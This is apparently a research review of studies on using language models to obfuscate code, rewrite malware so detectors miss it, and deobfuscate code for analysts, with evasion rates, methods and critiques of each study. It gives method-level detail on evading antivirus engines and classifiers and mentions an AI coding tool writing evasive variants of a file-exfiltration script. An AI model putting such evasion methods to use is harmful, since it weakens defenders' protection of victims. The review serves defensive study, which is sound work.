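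The researchers began with 10,000 Java programs from a public collection, all of which ran and had tests. A deterministic obfuscator made three versions of each program, one with renamed variables, one with dead code and one with encrypted strings. For each technique, the researchers fine-tuned five open-weight models with 7 to 15 billion parameters on 10,000 pairs of original and obfuscated programs. They used 1,000 pairs per technique for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.1-mini, which run only on the company's servers. Each fine-tuned version learned a single technique. The researchers then gave each version 300 new programs to obfuscate and ran the results.

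The researchers excluded StarCoder's results because it reproduced its input exactly, as CodeT5 had in MetamorphASM. This probably explains why the paper lists seven models but refers to six elsewhere. The paper describes its average scores as covering seven models, but they probably leave StarCoder out too, because an exact copy of a working program passes every test and the best score reported for any technique is 81.3 per cent.

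On average, 66.1 per cent of programs still worked after the models renamed variables, 46.5 per cent after they added dead code, and 17.5 per cent after they encrypted strings. The deterministic obfuscator scored 100 per cent on all three techniques. GPT-4.1-mini was best at renaming variables (81.3 per cent), while Mistral 7B was best at adding dead code (72.7 per cent) and encrypting strings (29.7 per cent).

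It may seem odd that a third of the renamed programs failed, since renaming is the simplest technique of all. But a model has to make the same replacement everywhere and keep different variables apart. If it gave the price and the tax in the tax function the same name, the result would be this:

```python
def f(a):
    a = a * 20 // 100
    return "Total: " + str(a + a)
```

For a price of 1000, the function returns "Total: 400" instead of "Total: 1200". It runs without any error message.

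Encrypting a string requires exact calculation. In the one-place shift used earlier, "Total: " becomes "Upubm;!". If a model wrote "Upubn;!" instead, only one of the seven characters would be wrong, but the program would print "Totam: 1200". A deterministic tool calculates each character, whereas a language model predicts what the encoded text should look like and has far more chances to make a mistake with real encryption schemes.

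Across all models and techniques in the experiment, 69 per cent of the failed programs failed silently, meaning they compiled and ran but gave wrong results. Another 27 per cent crashed, and 4 per cent did not compile. The share of silent failures rose from 62 per cent for renaming to 76 per cent for string encryption. Combined with the average scores, these shares suggest that about a fifth of all renamed programs, and more than 60 per cent of all programs with encrypted strings, ran normally but produced the wrong output.

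Someone who checked only that a program starts would miss all of these errors. Finding them requires tests that cover what the program is supposed to do, and for a large program, writing those tests may take longer than obfuscating the code.

### Gains from self-correction

The researchers also gave the models up to five chances to fix a program that failed to compile, crashed or failed a test, sending back the error message each time. Three models improved noticeably. The table gives the percentage of working programs before and after these repairs.

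| Model | Renaming, first attempt | Renaming, after five rounds | String encryption, first attempt | String encryption, after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76 | 96 | 22 | 47 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 81 | 95 | 23 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 70 | 74 | 30 | 34 |

The two OpenAI models came close to the deterministic tool on renaming. They also doubled their scores on string encryption but still failed at it more than half the time. The other models made no statistically significant progress. Repairs reduced the number of crashes and compilation errors but often increased the number of programs with wrong output.

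These gains probably overstate correctness somewhat, because the repairs were guided and judged by the same tests. Still, the rise from 76 to 96 per cent shows that a single attempt can badly understate what a model achieves when it can test its work. This matters for judging later systems, because coding agents routinely run a program, read the error message and try again.

### Copying the patterns in the training data

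An attacker might hope that a language model would invent kinds of obfuscation that defenders' tools have not encountered. Nikiema and colleagues tested whether models would invent new ways to obfuscate variable names. They fine-tuned the two OpenAI models on equal numbers of programs with three naming schemes: repetitions of easily confused letters such as "i" and "l", numbered names such as `var1` and `var2`, and a custom pattern containing random characters. Each model then obfuscated the 300 test programs five times.

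Nearly all of the 1,500 results from each model followed one of the three schemes. Fewer than 2 per cent mixed two of them. When a model produced something new, it was usually a simple recombination of elements from the training programs.

The models copied the three schemes but didn't use them equally often, although the schemes were equally common in the training data. GPT-3.5 used the repeated letters in 42 per cent of its results and the custom pattern in only 16 per cent, whereas GPT-4.1-mini used the custom pattern in 47 per cent and the repeated letters in 19 per cent. These figures don't support the researchers' claim that the models reproduced the frequencies of the training data.

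A model fine-tuned on the output of a deterministic obfuscator is therefore likely to leave traces similar to the obfuscator's, which would remove one advantage an attacker might gain from using a language model. The experiment covers only names, though, and a model trained on more varied examples might produce more varied results.

### Obfuscating without being able to deobfuscate

For the main test, the researchers gave the fine-tuned models programs that the deterministic tool had obfuscated and asked for readable versions. An attempt counted as a success if the result differed substantially from the obfuscated program and was about as readable as the original. The researchers tried a plain request, one with examples, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with both.

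When told to deobfuscate programs, the models had a success rate of 0 per cent for every technique. They mostly returned the obfuscated program with few changes and left almost all the dead code in place. Step-by-step reasoning made hardly any difference. Nikiema and colleagues call this "cognitive specialization" and contrast it with a success rate of more than 85 per cent at obfuscation. That figure does not fit their own averages of 66.1, 46.5 and 17.5 per cent.

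Nikiema and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning destroyed an ability the models had before. The experiment clearly shows that the fine-tuned models could not deobfuscate, but it is less clear that they had lost an ability, because the paper gives no deobfuscation scores for the same models before fine-tuning. In *The Code Barrier* (2025), members of the same group had asked 13 other models, without fine-tuning them, to describe and deobfuscate Java programs. Nikiema and colleagues cite that work as evidence that models already struggled with such tasks.

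To restore the missing ability, the researchers tried contrastive fine-tuning, which teaches a model to tell similar things from different ones. The model still learned to obfuscate programs, but it also had to judge whether two programs do the same thing. The right answer was yes for a program paired with its obfuscated version, and no for two readable programs with different functions. In the tax example, the model would learn that `add_tax` matches its renamed version but not a function that subtracts a discount. The training never included turning an obfuscated program into a readable one.

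After this training, GPT-4.1-mini undid the renaming in 52.03 per cent of cases, GPT-3.5-Turbo in 50.51 per cent and the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder in 39 per cent. Their new names were sensible, such as `currentCount` and `sumDigits`, which suggests that the models had inferred what the variables were for. The other open-weight models hardly improved, and no model learned to remove dead code or decrypt strings. The paper's introduction gives the method's success rate as 39 to 52 per cent across several types of transformation, but those figures apply only to renaming.

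The researchers also report that the models still obfuscated code as well as before, based on CodeBLEU scores that stayed at about 0.42 to 0.51. These scores don't measure whether the programs still worked.

Other training methods have models practise deobfuscation directly. Paul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ObscuraCoder*, included about 55 million pairs of original and obfuscated files in the initial training of a family of small models, which learned to translate in both directions. The obfuscation mainly replaced names with labels such as `VAR_0`. The training was meant to make the models better at understanding and completing ordinary code, and it did, because they could no longer rely on informative names. *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and two other models only to turn obfuscated code back into the original. A defender who wants a deobfuscator thus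 has better options than running an obfuscating model in reverse, and the failure that Nikiema and colleagues found is little evidence of what models trained to deobfuscate can do.

### What fine-tuning added

The clearest effect of fine-tuning was that most of the models began to transform the code at all. Before fine-tuning, when asked for the harder techniques, the models returned code nearly identical to the input, with CodeBLEU similarity scores of 0.74 to 1.0. After fine-tuning, similarity to the input fell to between 0.03 and 0.50, and similarity to the deterministic tool's version was between 0.49 and 0.78.

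The fine-tuned models had not learned to obfuscate code reliably without breaking it. The more a model's output differed from the original, the less often it worked. Cîrstoiu and Heng found a similar pattern when they prompted a model without fine-tuning, using a different language. Both results are consistent with each change carrying some risk of error, so that heavier obfuscation breaks more programs.

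How much fine-tuning improved correctness is unknown. The paper does not report the untuned models' pass rates, which would have been high but meaningless because a model that copies its input passes every test. The prompting studies offer little basis for comparison. Cîrstoiu and Heng got 72.8 per cent from a prompted model of similar size, which is more than the fine-tuned models' average for renaming alone, but the programs, tests and required changes were all different.

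Fine-tuning did not produce anything better than the existing deterministic obfuscator, and was unlikely to, because all the training examples came from that tool. A model that learned perfectly from them would only have matched it. Using the two OpenAI models cost about €800 in total, and training the open-weight models required four data-centre graphics processors. The deterministic obfuscator was free to download, needed no training and broke none of the programs.

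This limits what the experiment can show about the danger from fine-tuned models. A model trained by reinforcement learning isn't tied to examples in this way, and some researchers have scored such a model's attempts by whether a security product flagged them. Nikiema and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning or any kind of detection.

### No replication with the models of 2026

All the models in these experiments are far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. GPT-3.5-Turbo was already old when Nikiema and colleagues used it, GPT-4.1-mini was the smaller version of a model from April 2025, and most of the open-weight models had only about 7 billion parameters. No published study appears to have repeated the experiments with a 2026 model, so there are no comparable figures for how often today's best models break a program when they obfuscate it.

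Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* (2026) is the closest work with a more recent model, but it had a different aim. Engineers spent a week using Claude Opus 4.6 to help develop obfuscation for a small, harmless test program, and found that they could quickly make the program expensive for the same model to analyse. Because they worked on one program and repeatedly refined the result, this shows what skilled people can achieve with a strong model, but not how often a model would make errors when rewriting hundreds of unfamiliar programs.

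Much of the other recent research concerns reading obfuscated code rather than writing it. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026), for instance, cites several studies of whether models can deobfuscate programs or find flaws in them. This matters more to most defenders than whether models can write obfuscated code.

Stronger models would very probably do better than the 2025 averages. They make fewer programming mistakes, and as agents they can run tests and correct themselves for much longer than five rounds. The two OpenAI models had already nearly solved renaming once they had feedback. String encryption is harder to predict, because the 2025 models still failed at it more than half the time after five corrections. Repeating the experiment would take little more than the same 300 programs, a current model and a second set of tests that the model never sees.

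## Experiments that tested rewritten malware against detectors

Several groups have rewritten real malware, or small test programs that imitate it, and run detectors on the results. Static detectors usually flagged the new versions less often than the originals. Detectors that watch a program run handled rewritten code better, though fewer researchers have tested them.

The oldest of these studies, Botacin's *GPThreats-3* (2023), is now mainly of historical interest. It tested GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. According to *LLM-Generated Samples for Android Malware Detection* (2025), GPT-3 struggled to write complete malware from a broad description, but it could write smaller pieces and turn existing malware into new variants. Huang, Pa Pa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of ChatGPT Assisted Polymorphic Malware on Antivirus Detection*, note that some of these variants evaded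 antivirus products. Strong models no longer have GPT-3's difficulty with complete programs. Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026), in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write test programs from a specification and obtained 200 that passed their tests, 142 of them without correction.

### Rewriting scripts to fool a classifier

In *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t* (December 2024), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested whether a language model could rewrite malicious JavaScript so that the company's own classifier labelled it harmless. The team had the model rewrite a few hundred scripts. A separate tool simulated each new version along several possible paths and listed its actions, such as redirecting the visitor or contacting a server. The team discarded every version that behaved differently from the original. The classifier's label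 changed from malicious to harmless 88 per cent of the time.

The behaviour check makes this stronger evidence than MetamorphASM, where nobody ran the rewritten code. The check would catch many of the silent failures that Nikiema and colleagues found, though it doesn't prove that the scripts were equivalent, because a simulation can miss some paths.

However, the researchers achieved the 88 per cent under favourable conditions. They could see how suspicious each version was rated by their classifier and used this to choose among the rewrites. Someone attacking a commercial product from outside rarely has such detailed information. Unit 42 also uploaded rewritten scripts to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with dozens of security companies' detection engines. The team reports "significant reductions" in the number of engines that flagged the scripts, but gives figures for only one script.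 Thirteen engines had flagged the original, and none flagged the rewrite, even four days later. So a rewrite aimed at one classifier can fool others too, but one script isn't enough to tell how often.

Unit 42's detailed examples come from phishing pages, which imitate a login page to steal passwords. Getting past a classifier may help phishers more than most other criminals, because their script only has to run in a browser until the visitor types a password, while a program that must stay on a company's computers for weeks gives defenders many more chances to notice it.

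### Why a model's rewrites look natural

Unit 42 also compared the model's rewrites with the output of a popular deterministic obfuscator, which leaves traces that defenders can recognise. To illustrate the difference, here is the tax function from the beginning, rewritten first in the style of a conventional tool and then in the style of a language model.

```python
# conventional tool
def _0x4e1c(_0x2b7f):
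    _0x91aa = _0x2b7f * 0x14 // 0x64
    return "\x54\x6f\x74\x61\x6c\x3a\x20" + str(_0x2b7f + _0x91aa)

# language model
def format_amount(amount):
    # amount is in cents
    surcharge = amount * 20 // 100
    return "Total: " + str(amount + surcharge)
```

Both functions return "Total: 1200" for a price of 1000. Nobody would write the tool's version by hand, and a signature for its peculiar names would match many other programs run through the same tool. The model's version looks like ordinary code because the model learned to program from code that people wrote and tends to choose names and comments a person might choose.

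Unit 42 measured this with entropy. On a random selection of scripts, the model's rewrites stayed much closer in entropy to the originals than the tool's output did. Mohseni and colleagues had taken a change of 10 to 20 per cent as a sign of good obfuscation, but a smaller change may be better for escaping notice.

Natural-looking code is also easier for an analyst to read. The arithmetic in the model's version of the tax function is as plain as in the original. A program rewritten this way is harder to recognise and may get past a classifier, but an analyst may still understand it in a few minutes.

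### Rewritten malware as training data

The same rewriting can help defenders train classifiers. If a rewrite leaves a malicious script's behaviour unchanged, the new version is malicious too, so the defender gets another labelled example without taking up an analyst's time.

Suppose a company wants a classifier to find functions that add tax, and every such function in the training data contains the word "tax". The classifier may learn to look for that word and miss the version above that says `surcharge`. If the company adds that version to the training data with the correct label, the word becomes a less reliable clue, and the classifier has to give more weight to others, such as the calculation. Defenders need functional correctness as much as attackers do, because if the model had broken the arithmetic in its rewrite, the company would be training its classifier on a wrong label.

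Unit 42 used a language model to make 10,000 rewritten versions of phishing scripts from 2021 and earlier, then added them to the classifier's training data and retrained it. The classifier's detection rate on real malicious scripts from 2022 and later rose by 10 per cent. This is a better test than trying the classifier on more of the model's rewrites, because criminals wrote the later scripts. Unit 42 suggests that retraining made the classifier less sensitive to the kind of superficial changes that real malware also goes through over time.

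The size of the gain is hard to judge because Unit 42 gives no starting rate and doesn't say whether 10 per cent is a relative increase or a number of percentage points. A classifier that caught 70 per cent of the scripts before retraining would catch 77 per cent afterwards in the first case and 80 per cent in the second. Unit 42 also gives no figures for false alarms or for how often the same rewriting fooled the retrained classifier. The team didn't report retraining on the output of an ordinary obfuscator, so the gain may come more from having many variants than from using a language model to write them.

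*LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) did measure whether retraining protects against the attack itself. The experiment used language models to alter the features that describe an app to a detector, rather than the app's code. Before retraining, these changes fooled the detectors up to 97.52 per cent of the time. Adding 200 altered examples to the training data didn't stop the attack, but it cut the success rate by more than 30 per cent on average across three detectors, and by 40 to 48 per cent for the one that improved most.

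Attackers and defenders were producing malware variants automatically before they used language models. *Phantomware* (2026), which presents a method of generating training data for detectors, cites earlier work that produced variants with genetic algorithms and neural networks.

### Rewriting Windows programs

Akil, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLMalMorph*, studied larger programs. They took the source code of ten Windows malware programs, between 230 and about 8,000 lines long, and had an open-weight model rewrite parts of it. The model had 22 billion parameters and no fine-tuning for the task. The researchers produced 618 variants, submitted them to VirusTotal, and defined each variant's detection rate as the share of engines that flagged it.

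Of the 618 variants, 449 (72.7 per cent) had a lower detection rate than the original. That figure counts any fall, however small. VirusTotal's results vary somewhat between scans, though the researchers averaged three scans to reduce the effect. Even if rewriting had made no difference, chance might have put about half the variants below the original.

The average falls in detection are more informative. The shortest program's detection rate dropped from 72 to 41 per cent. For several of the more complex programs, the average fell by 10 to 15 percentage points, while for three others it hardly changed. One program went from 83 to 72 per cent, so more than two-thirds of the engines still flagged its average variant. Customers of the other engines would have had less protection, but many engines still detected most of these variants.

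The paper also reports success rates of up to 91 per cent against a machine-learning classifier. The researchers tried three classifiers, but at the strict setting they chose, two flagged none of the ten original programs and the third flagged only four. They could therefore test evasion only against the third classifier, using those four programs. They had used six approaches to rewriting, which gives 24 combinations of program and approach. The 91 per cent is the best result from any combination, and in 15 of the 24 no variant evaded the classifier.

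For the same four programs, Akil and colleagues compared the language model's variants with those of Malguise, an existing program that modifies finished malware files without a language model. On VirusTotal, the average detection rate of the model's variants was between 2.4 and 6.0 percentage points lower than Malguise's for three programs and 1.6 points higher for the fourth. Akil and colleagues call the improvements marginal. This comparison is the closest the study comes to measuring uplift, but it is rough, because Malguise made only one variant of each program and aimed it at the classifier rather than at antivirus engines.

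Many of the less-detected variants no longer did what the originals did. To check this, the researchers recorded the requests each program made to the operating system and looked for the original's requests, in the same order, among the variant's. The score is

s = length of the longest common sequence / number of requests by the original

Suppose a text editor opens a file, reads it, writes to it and closes it. A variant that makes the same four requests and also checks the date scores 4/4 = 1, because extra requests don't count against it. A variant that doesn't write to the file scores 3/4 = 0.75. Akil and colleagues counted a variant as working if it scored at least 0.96, a threshold they chose after comparing a selection of variants with their originals in a sandbox.

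By this standard, the share of less-detected variants that still worked ranged from about 20 per cent for one program to 86 per cent for another. The simple average across the ten programs was 52 per cent. Fewer than three-quarters of the 618 variants had a lower detection rate, so probably well under half were both less detected and still working. The approach that reduced detection most consistently also did poorly at preserving the behaviour of three programs. Heavier changes had also tended to break more programs in the experiments on harmless code.

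One author, an expert in this kind of malware research, also had to correct errors that stopped the variants from compiling. This took 13.67 hours, or about 80 seconds per variant, which is little time for someone with the necessary skill. The pass rates therefore reflect the work of both the model and the expert, and the model alone would have done worse.

Akil and colleagues did not aim their variants at any particular detector, but a model can also be trained against a single product. In 2025 the news site OODA Loop reported that a small open-weight model, trained this way over three months for about $1,500, had evaded one commercial product about 8 per cent of the time.

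### Tests that ran the variants

Scanning services only partly show how well a computer is protected. Akil and colleagues acknowledge that their engines rely mainly on signatures and static analysis, whereas an installed product may also monitor what a program does. A variant that passes a scan still has to reach the victim, run without being stopped and do its damage before anyone reacts. None of these experiments followed a variant through an attack on a defended network.

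An older study used a much weaker model but came closer to realistic conditions than most later ones. Huang and colleagues wrote four small test programs that imitated common types of malware and had GPT-3.5 rewrite each one 100 times. Only 211 of the 400 rewrites compiled and kept the original's function, even though no original was longer than 100 lines. The researchers then tested 160 working variants, in two batches of 80, against six antivirus products installed on virtual machines.

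One test program imitated ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for restoring them. During the first week, scans by all six products missed every variant of it in the batch. But when the variants ran, behaviour monitoring in three of the products caught all of them. Rewriting had changed the code, but the program still had to encrypt files and delete the originals, which few legitimate programs do.

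Behaviour monitoring was less useful against the other test programs because few of the products reacted to what those programs did. Rewriting is very unlikely to be the cause, since it did not change their behaviour. Dynamic analysis helps only when the defender's software recognises the behaviour as malicious.

The missed scans aren't clear evidence of the effect of rewriting either. Before rewriting, most of VirusTotal's 72 engines had already missed three of the four originals, with only 6, 7 and 12 engines flagging them. These were new programs that most security companies had never seen. Huang and colleagues don't report how the six installed products dealt with the originals. Some variants were also almost identical to their originals. On a text-similarity scale where 1 means an exact match, the rewrites of one program averaged 0.96.

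After the first week, the researchers uploaded the first batch to VirusTotal. When they repeated the tests about three months later, five of the six products detected variants of two of the programs by scanning, including one program that no product had detected before. With the second batch, scan detections of two programs rose the day after the upload. Huang and colleagues infer that security companies get new samples from VirusTotal. Defenders may therefore soon detect a variant once they have a copy, although Unit 42's example went undetected for at least four days.

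*Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware* (Roedig, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison between static and dynamic analysis with a modern AI coding tool. The test program was a short script that packed up a folder and sent it to a server on the same computer. The tool wrote six more versions, each of which evaded the static detection rules in force at the time, and the researchers had the rules updated after each round. The code changed each time, but it behaved largely the same when run, and monitoring continued to pick up the same signs.

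That supports the earlier ransomware result, but the experiment covers only one script and seven versions of it. The static rules were also easy to defeat, because the same AI tool had written them for this script and the initial rules looked for specific details that a new version could leave out. A commercial product with thousands of rules and a trained classifier might have been harder to evade. However, the researchers used plain requests that required little programming knowledge, and the tool did not refuse them.

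Hortea and colleagues tested static analysis alone, on a larger scale, and found that it could fail in one way and succeed in another. Their 200 programs all performed the same task of finding certain files, encrypting them and sending them elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 100 without being asked for variety and 100 with instructions to differ from earlier versions. The average cost per program was between $0.41 and $0.73, depending on the group.

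The researchers applied clustering, which sorts similar files into families so that analysts can deal with them together. For three of the program's four parts, clustering failed to place 88 to 93 per cent of the deliberately varied versions in any family. This could leave analysts with more samples that look new and need closer inspection. But a single signature matched all 200 programs, because the model had varied the inside of each part without changing how the parts connected.

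The researchers had specified those connections themselves, so real malware may not have such a constant feature. They excluded signatures made up only of standard elements of the programming language, but did not test the remaining ones on harmless programs to count false alarms. The result shows that code can look very different to a clustering method and still contain something a simple signature can match, but it doesn't show that defenders will always find such a signature.

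Hortea and colleagues also tested seven small open-weight models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, on the first part of the task. Five never produced a working version, and the best succeeded in 5.1 per cent of 2,480 attempts. That model scored higher than Claude on the study's measures of variety, but the researchers attribute this to broken code rather than skilful variation.

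## Experiments on whether AI and human analysts can undo obfuscation

A rewritten program that gets past a scanner may still reach an analyst, who may use a language model to help read it. The best models tested in 2026 answered questions about obfuscated code almost as well as questions about plain code. They were less reliable when they had to give an exact answer or produce a clean, working program. Researchers have also compared reverse engineers working with and without AI, but on programs that were not obfuscated.

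### Four tasks for a model

An analyst can ask a model to summarise an obfuscated program, judge whether it is malicious, extract indicators such as server addresses, or write a clean, working version. A model can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another.

A model could correctly summarise the flattened tax function shown at the beginning as adding a fifth to a price after reading little more than the line `b = a * 20 // 100`. To extract the hidden text, it has to move all seven characters of "Upubm;!" back by one place. One wrong character wouldn't affect the summary, but if the text were the address of a criminal's server, the defender would block the wrong address. To produce a clean version, the model has to get everything right, including the branch that never runs. It may need hardly any understanding to judge whether the function is malicious, because it can guess from the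 fact that someone obfuscated the code.

Early studies, using models that are now obsolete, already treated some of these tasks separately. In *Large Language Models for Code Analysis*, Fang, Miao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three open-weight models to explain obfuscated JavaScript. They also asked for clean versions of entries from a contest for confusing C programs, and checked whether these versions would compile and run. They concluded that the models were useful for code analysis but had limitations. Patsakis and co-authors later tried several models on scripts from Emotet, a malware campaign that spread by email. *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* reports that they found the models could interpret obfuscated scripts but needed fine-tuning to do so reliably.

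### Answering questions about obfuscated code

Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, gave four small open-weight models true-or-false questions about the output of Java programs, before and after obfuscating the programs by renaming, dead code, flattening or indirect function calls. Accuracy fell by between 5.7 and 12.5 percentage points. Qwen2.5 7B, the weakest model on one set of programs, dropped from 76.5 to 64.0 per cent on that set. If true and false answers were equally common, guessing would score 50 per cent, and the model would have lost almost half its advantage over guessing.

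An example from the same study suggests why. When a function was called `binomialCoefficient`, the model recalled the formula from the name. After obfuscation, it worked through the code step by step. It gave the right answer both times, but working step by step leaves more room for error. Rong and colleagues cite an experiment in which obfuscation also made people less accurate at predicting a program's output. Without retraining the models, Rong and colleagues recovered much of their lost accuracy by directing their attention to the statements that affect the result.

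Larger models seem to lose less performance when code is obfuscated. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OASIF*, took 30 pieces of assembly code and made four obfuscated versions of each, three with a single technique and one with all three combined. They asked the models 450 questions about the code, and GPT-5.4 graded the answers on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 averaged 76.8 on the original code and 74.0 on the code with all three techniques. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 80.2 to 74.8, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 69.0 to 59.8. GPT-5 scored higher on flattened code than on the originals, so differences of a few points may mean little. The grades covered helpfulness and detail as well as accuracy, so a fluent answer with a mistake could still score well.

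Asking a model to classify obfuscated code may be riskier than asking it to explain the code. In *Digital Camouflage*, Böke and Torka (2025) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 to classify 40 C functions before and after the functions were obfuscated during compilation, the step that turns source code into machine code. Precision (the share of flagged functions that belong in the category) and recall (the share of functions in the category that the model flags) fell after obfuscation, and some models did substantially worse.

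None of the 40 functions was chosen as malware, although the paper describes the experiment as malware detection. Twenty contained security flaws, which are mistakes that an attacker could exploit, and twenty did not. Recognising a programmer's mistake is different from recognising a program written to do harm. The sample is also small, so missing one more of the 20 flawed functions lowers recall by five percentage points. The experiment gives reason to distrust a model's one-word verdict on obfuscated code, but it doesn't show how often a model would let malware through.

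### Shorter code is not always correct code

Analysts sometimes need a readable program rather than an answer. Beste, Menguy and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of LLMs for Code Deobfuscation*, fine-tuned two models to simplify source code that had gone through up to seven obfuscation techniques in succession. In the hardest setting, their best model shortened the programs by 89.21 per cent on average. The fine-tuned models consistently outperformed general-purpose models and compiler optimisation, which removes redundant code automatically. They also passed a test of whether they were only recalling memorised programs.

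Length here means the total number of operators, such as `+`, and operands, such as `a`. One expression from the tax function shows what a reduction in length can conceal.

```python
(a ^ b) + 2 * (a & b)   # obfuscated: length 9
a + b                   # correct: length 3
a                       # wrong: length 1
```

Not counting brackets, the obfuscated expression has four operators and five operands. The correct simplification shortens it by 67 per cent and the wrong one by 89 per cent. A large reduction is a good sign only if the program still does the same thing, and Beste and colleagues report difficulties with correctness.

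Malware usually reaches analysts as machine code, so they often start with a decompiler, which turns it into pseudocode that resembles source code. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tested ten models on such pseudocode with a benchmark called BinDeobfBench. The researchers took 2,092 C and C++ programs written for programming problems and applied six obfuscation techniques, singly and in every combination. They also varied the processor type and compiler settings, and sampled 500 functions for each configuration.

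Pseudocode generally doesn't run, so the researchers could not test whether the models' versions worked. They estimated how well each version preserved the original's meaning with the formula

S = 0.55 × E + 0.45 × J

E is the similarity between the two functions, as measured by a small language model trained for the purpose. J is the number of inputs, global variables, function calls and return values the functions share, divided by the number that occur in either. If E is 0.8 and the functions share three of five elements, S is 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.6, or 0.71. On test data, a matching pair scored higher than a mismatched one about 93 per cent of the time. The score can still miss small errors, such as a tax function that charges 5 per cent instead of 20, because the function has the same inputs and calls as the original.

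The table gives these scores as percentages. The second column scores the obfuscated function against the original before any model has worked on it, so a successful deobfuscator should score higher.

| Technique | Left obfuscated | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | ChatDEOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading extra branches | 71.0 | 69.4 | 68.1 | 72.5 |
| Substituted instructions | 86.2 | 81.6 | 79.0 | 82.6 |
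| Control-flow flattening | 68.2 | 72.2 | 78.2 | 74.0 |
| Disguised arithmetic | 73.7 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 75.3 |
| Opaque predicates | 70.0 | 63.1 | 66.6 | 80.1 |
| Simple steps split into several | 60.8 | 57.4 | 56.8 | 85.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o each produced code that was further from the original than the obfuscated code they were given on four of the six techniques. OpenAI's o1, which isn't in the table, did so on all six. ChatDEOB, a model with only 7 billion parameters that the researchers fine-tuned for deobfuscation, produced code that was closer to the original on five. This supports their conclusion that training for the task matters more than size. But ChatDEOB also had an advantage because it was trained on programs from the same collection as the test programs, though not on the test programs themselves.

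The researchers also conclude that reasoning ability matters more than size. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem before answering, did perform best with all six techniques combined, scoring 62.9 against 58.3 for ChatDEOB. The evidence from single techniques is mixed. DeepSeek-V3 comes from the same base model as R1 but lacks R1's reasoning training. R1 beat it on three techniques and lost on the other three, and its only large advantage, of about ten points, was on flattened code.

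D810, a conventional tool, scored 75.2 on flattened code, higher than R1, and its output matched the original code's wording much more closely. It follows fixed rules that cover only certain obfuscation techniques, and the researchers left it out of the test of combined techniques because it could not process them.

All the models were better at simplifying code. CodeLlama, for example, reduced an estimate of the effort needed to read the disguised arithmetic from 49.8 to 7.6, slightly below the 7.75 of the original programs. But its score for meaning fell from 73.7 to 66.9, so it probably removed parts of the calculation along with the disguise.

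The researchers also collected the source code of real backdoors, botnets and trojans, recompiled it with obfuscation and selected 500 functions. This test is closer to an analyst's work than tests on competition programs are, though an analyst would have to understand a whole program. DeepSeek-R1 reduced the estimated reading effort by about 60 per cent but had trouble preserving the meaning of obfuscated arithmetic. ChatDEOB preserved meaning best. The conventional tools did poorly on variations their rules did not cover.

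### Mistakes in assembly code

Average scores are little help in understanding the mistakes models make. *Deconstructing Obfuscation* (Tkachenko, Suskevic and Adolphi, 2025) examined these mistakes in detail on a single harmless function, which does one of four calculations depending on the remainder when its input is divided by four. The researchers, who work for Promon, a company that sells software protection, obfuscated the function with misleading branches, substituted instructions and flattening, separately and together. They gave the assembly code to eight commercial models and rated how much help each model needed, from 0 (none) to 5 (so much that it would have to start again).

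Claude 3.7 Sonnet removed the misleading branches without help, and GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 undid flattening without help. No model undid instruction substitution unaided. All eight models failed when the researchers combined the techniques. Five received the worst rating, and three produced nothing useful.

GPT-4o failed on an opaque predicate much like the one in the tax function. It misread the condition and based its explanation of the program on a branch that can't run. Its final answer looked like a tidy program, but the function meant to do the calculation contained only a comment about performing the real operations.

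GPT-4.5 at first got a calculation slightly wrong. The two lines below show the mistake, with 8 in place of the program's much larger constant.

```python
(n | 8) * (n ^ 2)         # correct
(n | 8) * ((n | 8) ^ 2)   # the model's version
```

For n = 4, the first line gives 72 and the second gives 168. Both look reasonable, so an analyst with only the model's version would have no obvious reason to doubt it. Tkachenko and colleagues sort the errors they found into five types, including misreading conditions, confusing the order of steps and changing the arithmetic.

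One function is a narrow basis for general conclusions, and all these models date from early 2025 or before. Engineers at the security company Quarkslab had already recovered the same function with conventional methods, mainly symbolic execution, but this took considerable manual work and specialised knowledge.

### Adding symbolic execution

Symbolic execution runs a program on unknowns instead of actual inputs. In the tax function, the price would stay an unknown number, a. Each time the program branches, the tool records the condition for taking each path. It then uses a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, to check whether any input meets that condition. Here is the function's opaque predicate again.

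```python
if a * (a + 1) % 2 == 1:
    return k
```

The solver finds no whole number that makes the condition true, so the tool discards that path. On the remaining path, the tool derives a formula that adds a fifth to the price and rounds the result down to a whole cent. Unlike a language model, it doesn't guess what the code means.

The difficulty is the number of paths. Twenty independent yes-or-no branches give 2²⁰ paths, more than a million, and an obfuscator can easily add more branches. The solver may also get stuck on complicated arithmetic.

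*Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?*, by Feng and Saha, tested whether symbolic execution can make a language model more accurate at deobfuscation. They obfuscated 170 C programs in four ways and fine-tuned three models to recover the originals from the resulting 680 variants. One version of each model received only the obfuscated code, while the other also received output from KLEE, a symbolic execution tool, including the conditions for each path and sample inputs.

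The table shows the results for the best model, GPT-4.1-mini. The behaviour score runs from 0 to 100.

| Technique | Compiles, code only | Compiles, with KLEE | Behaviour, code only | Behaviour, with KLEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised arithmetic | 93.8% | 96.9% | 86.1 | 94.7 |
| Disguised branch conditions | 84.8% | 93.9% | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Control-flow flattening | 75.8% | 87.9% | 71.8 | 79.0 |
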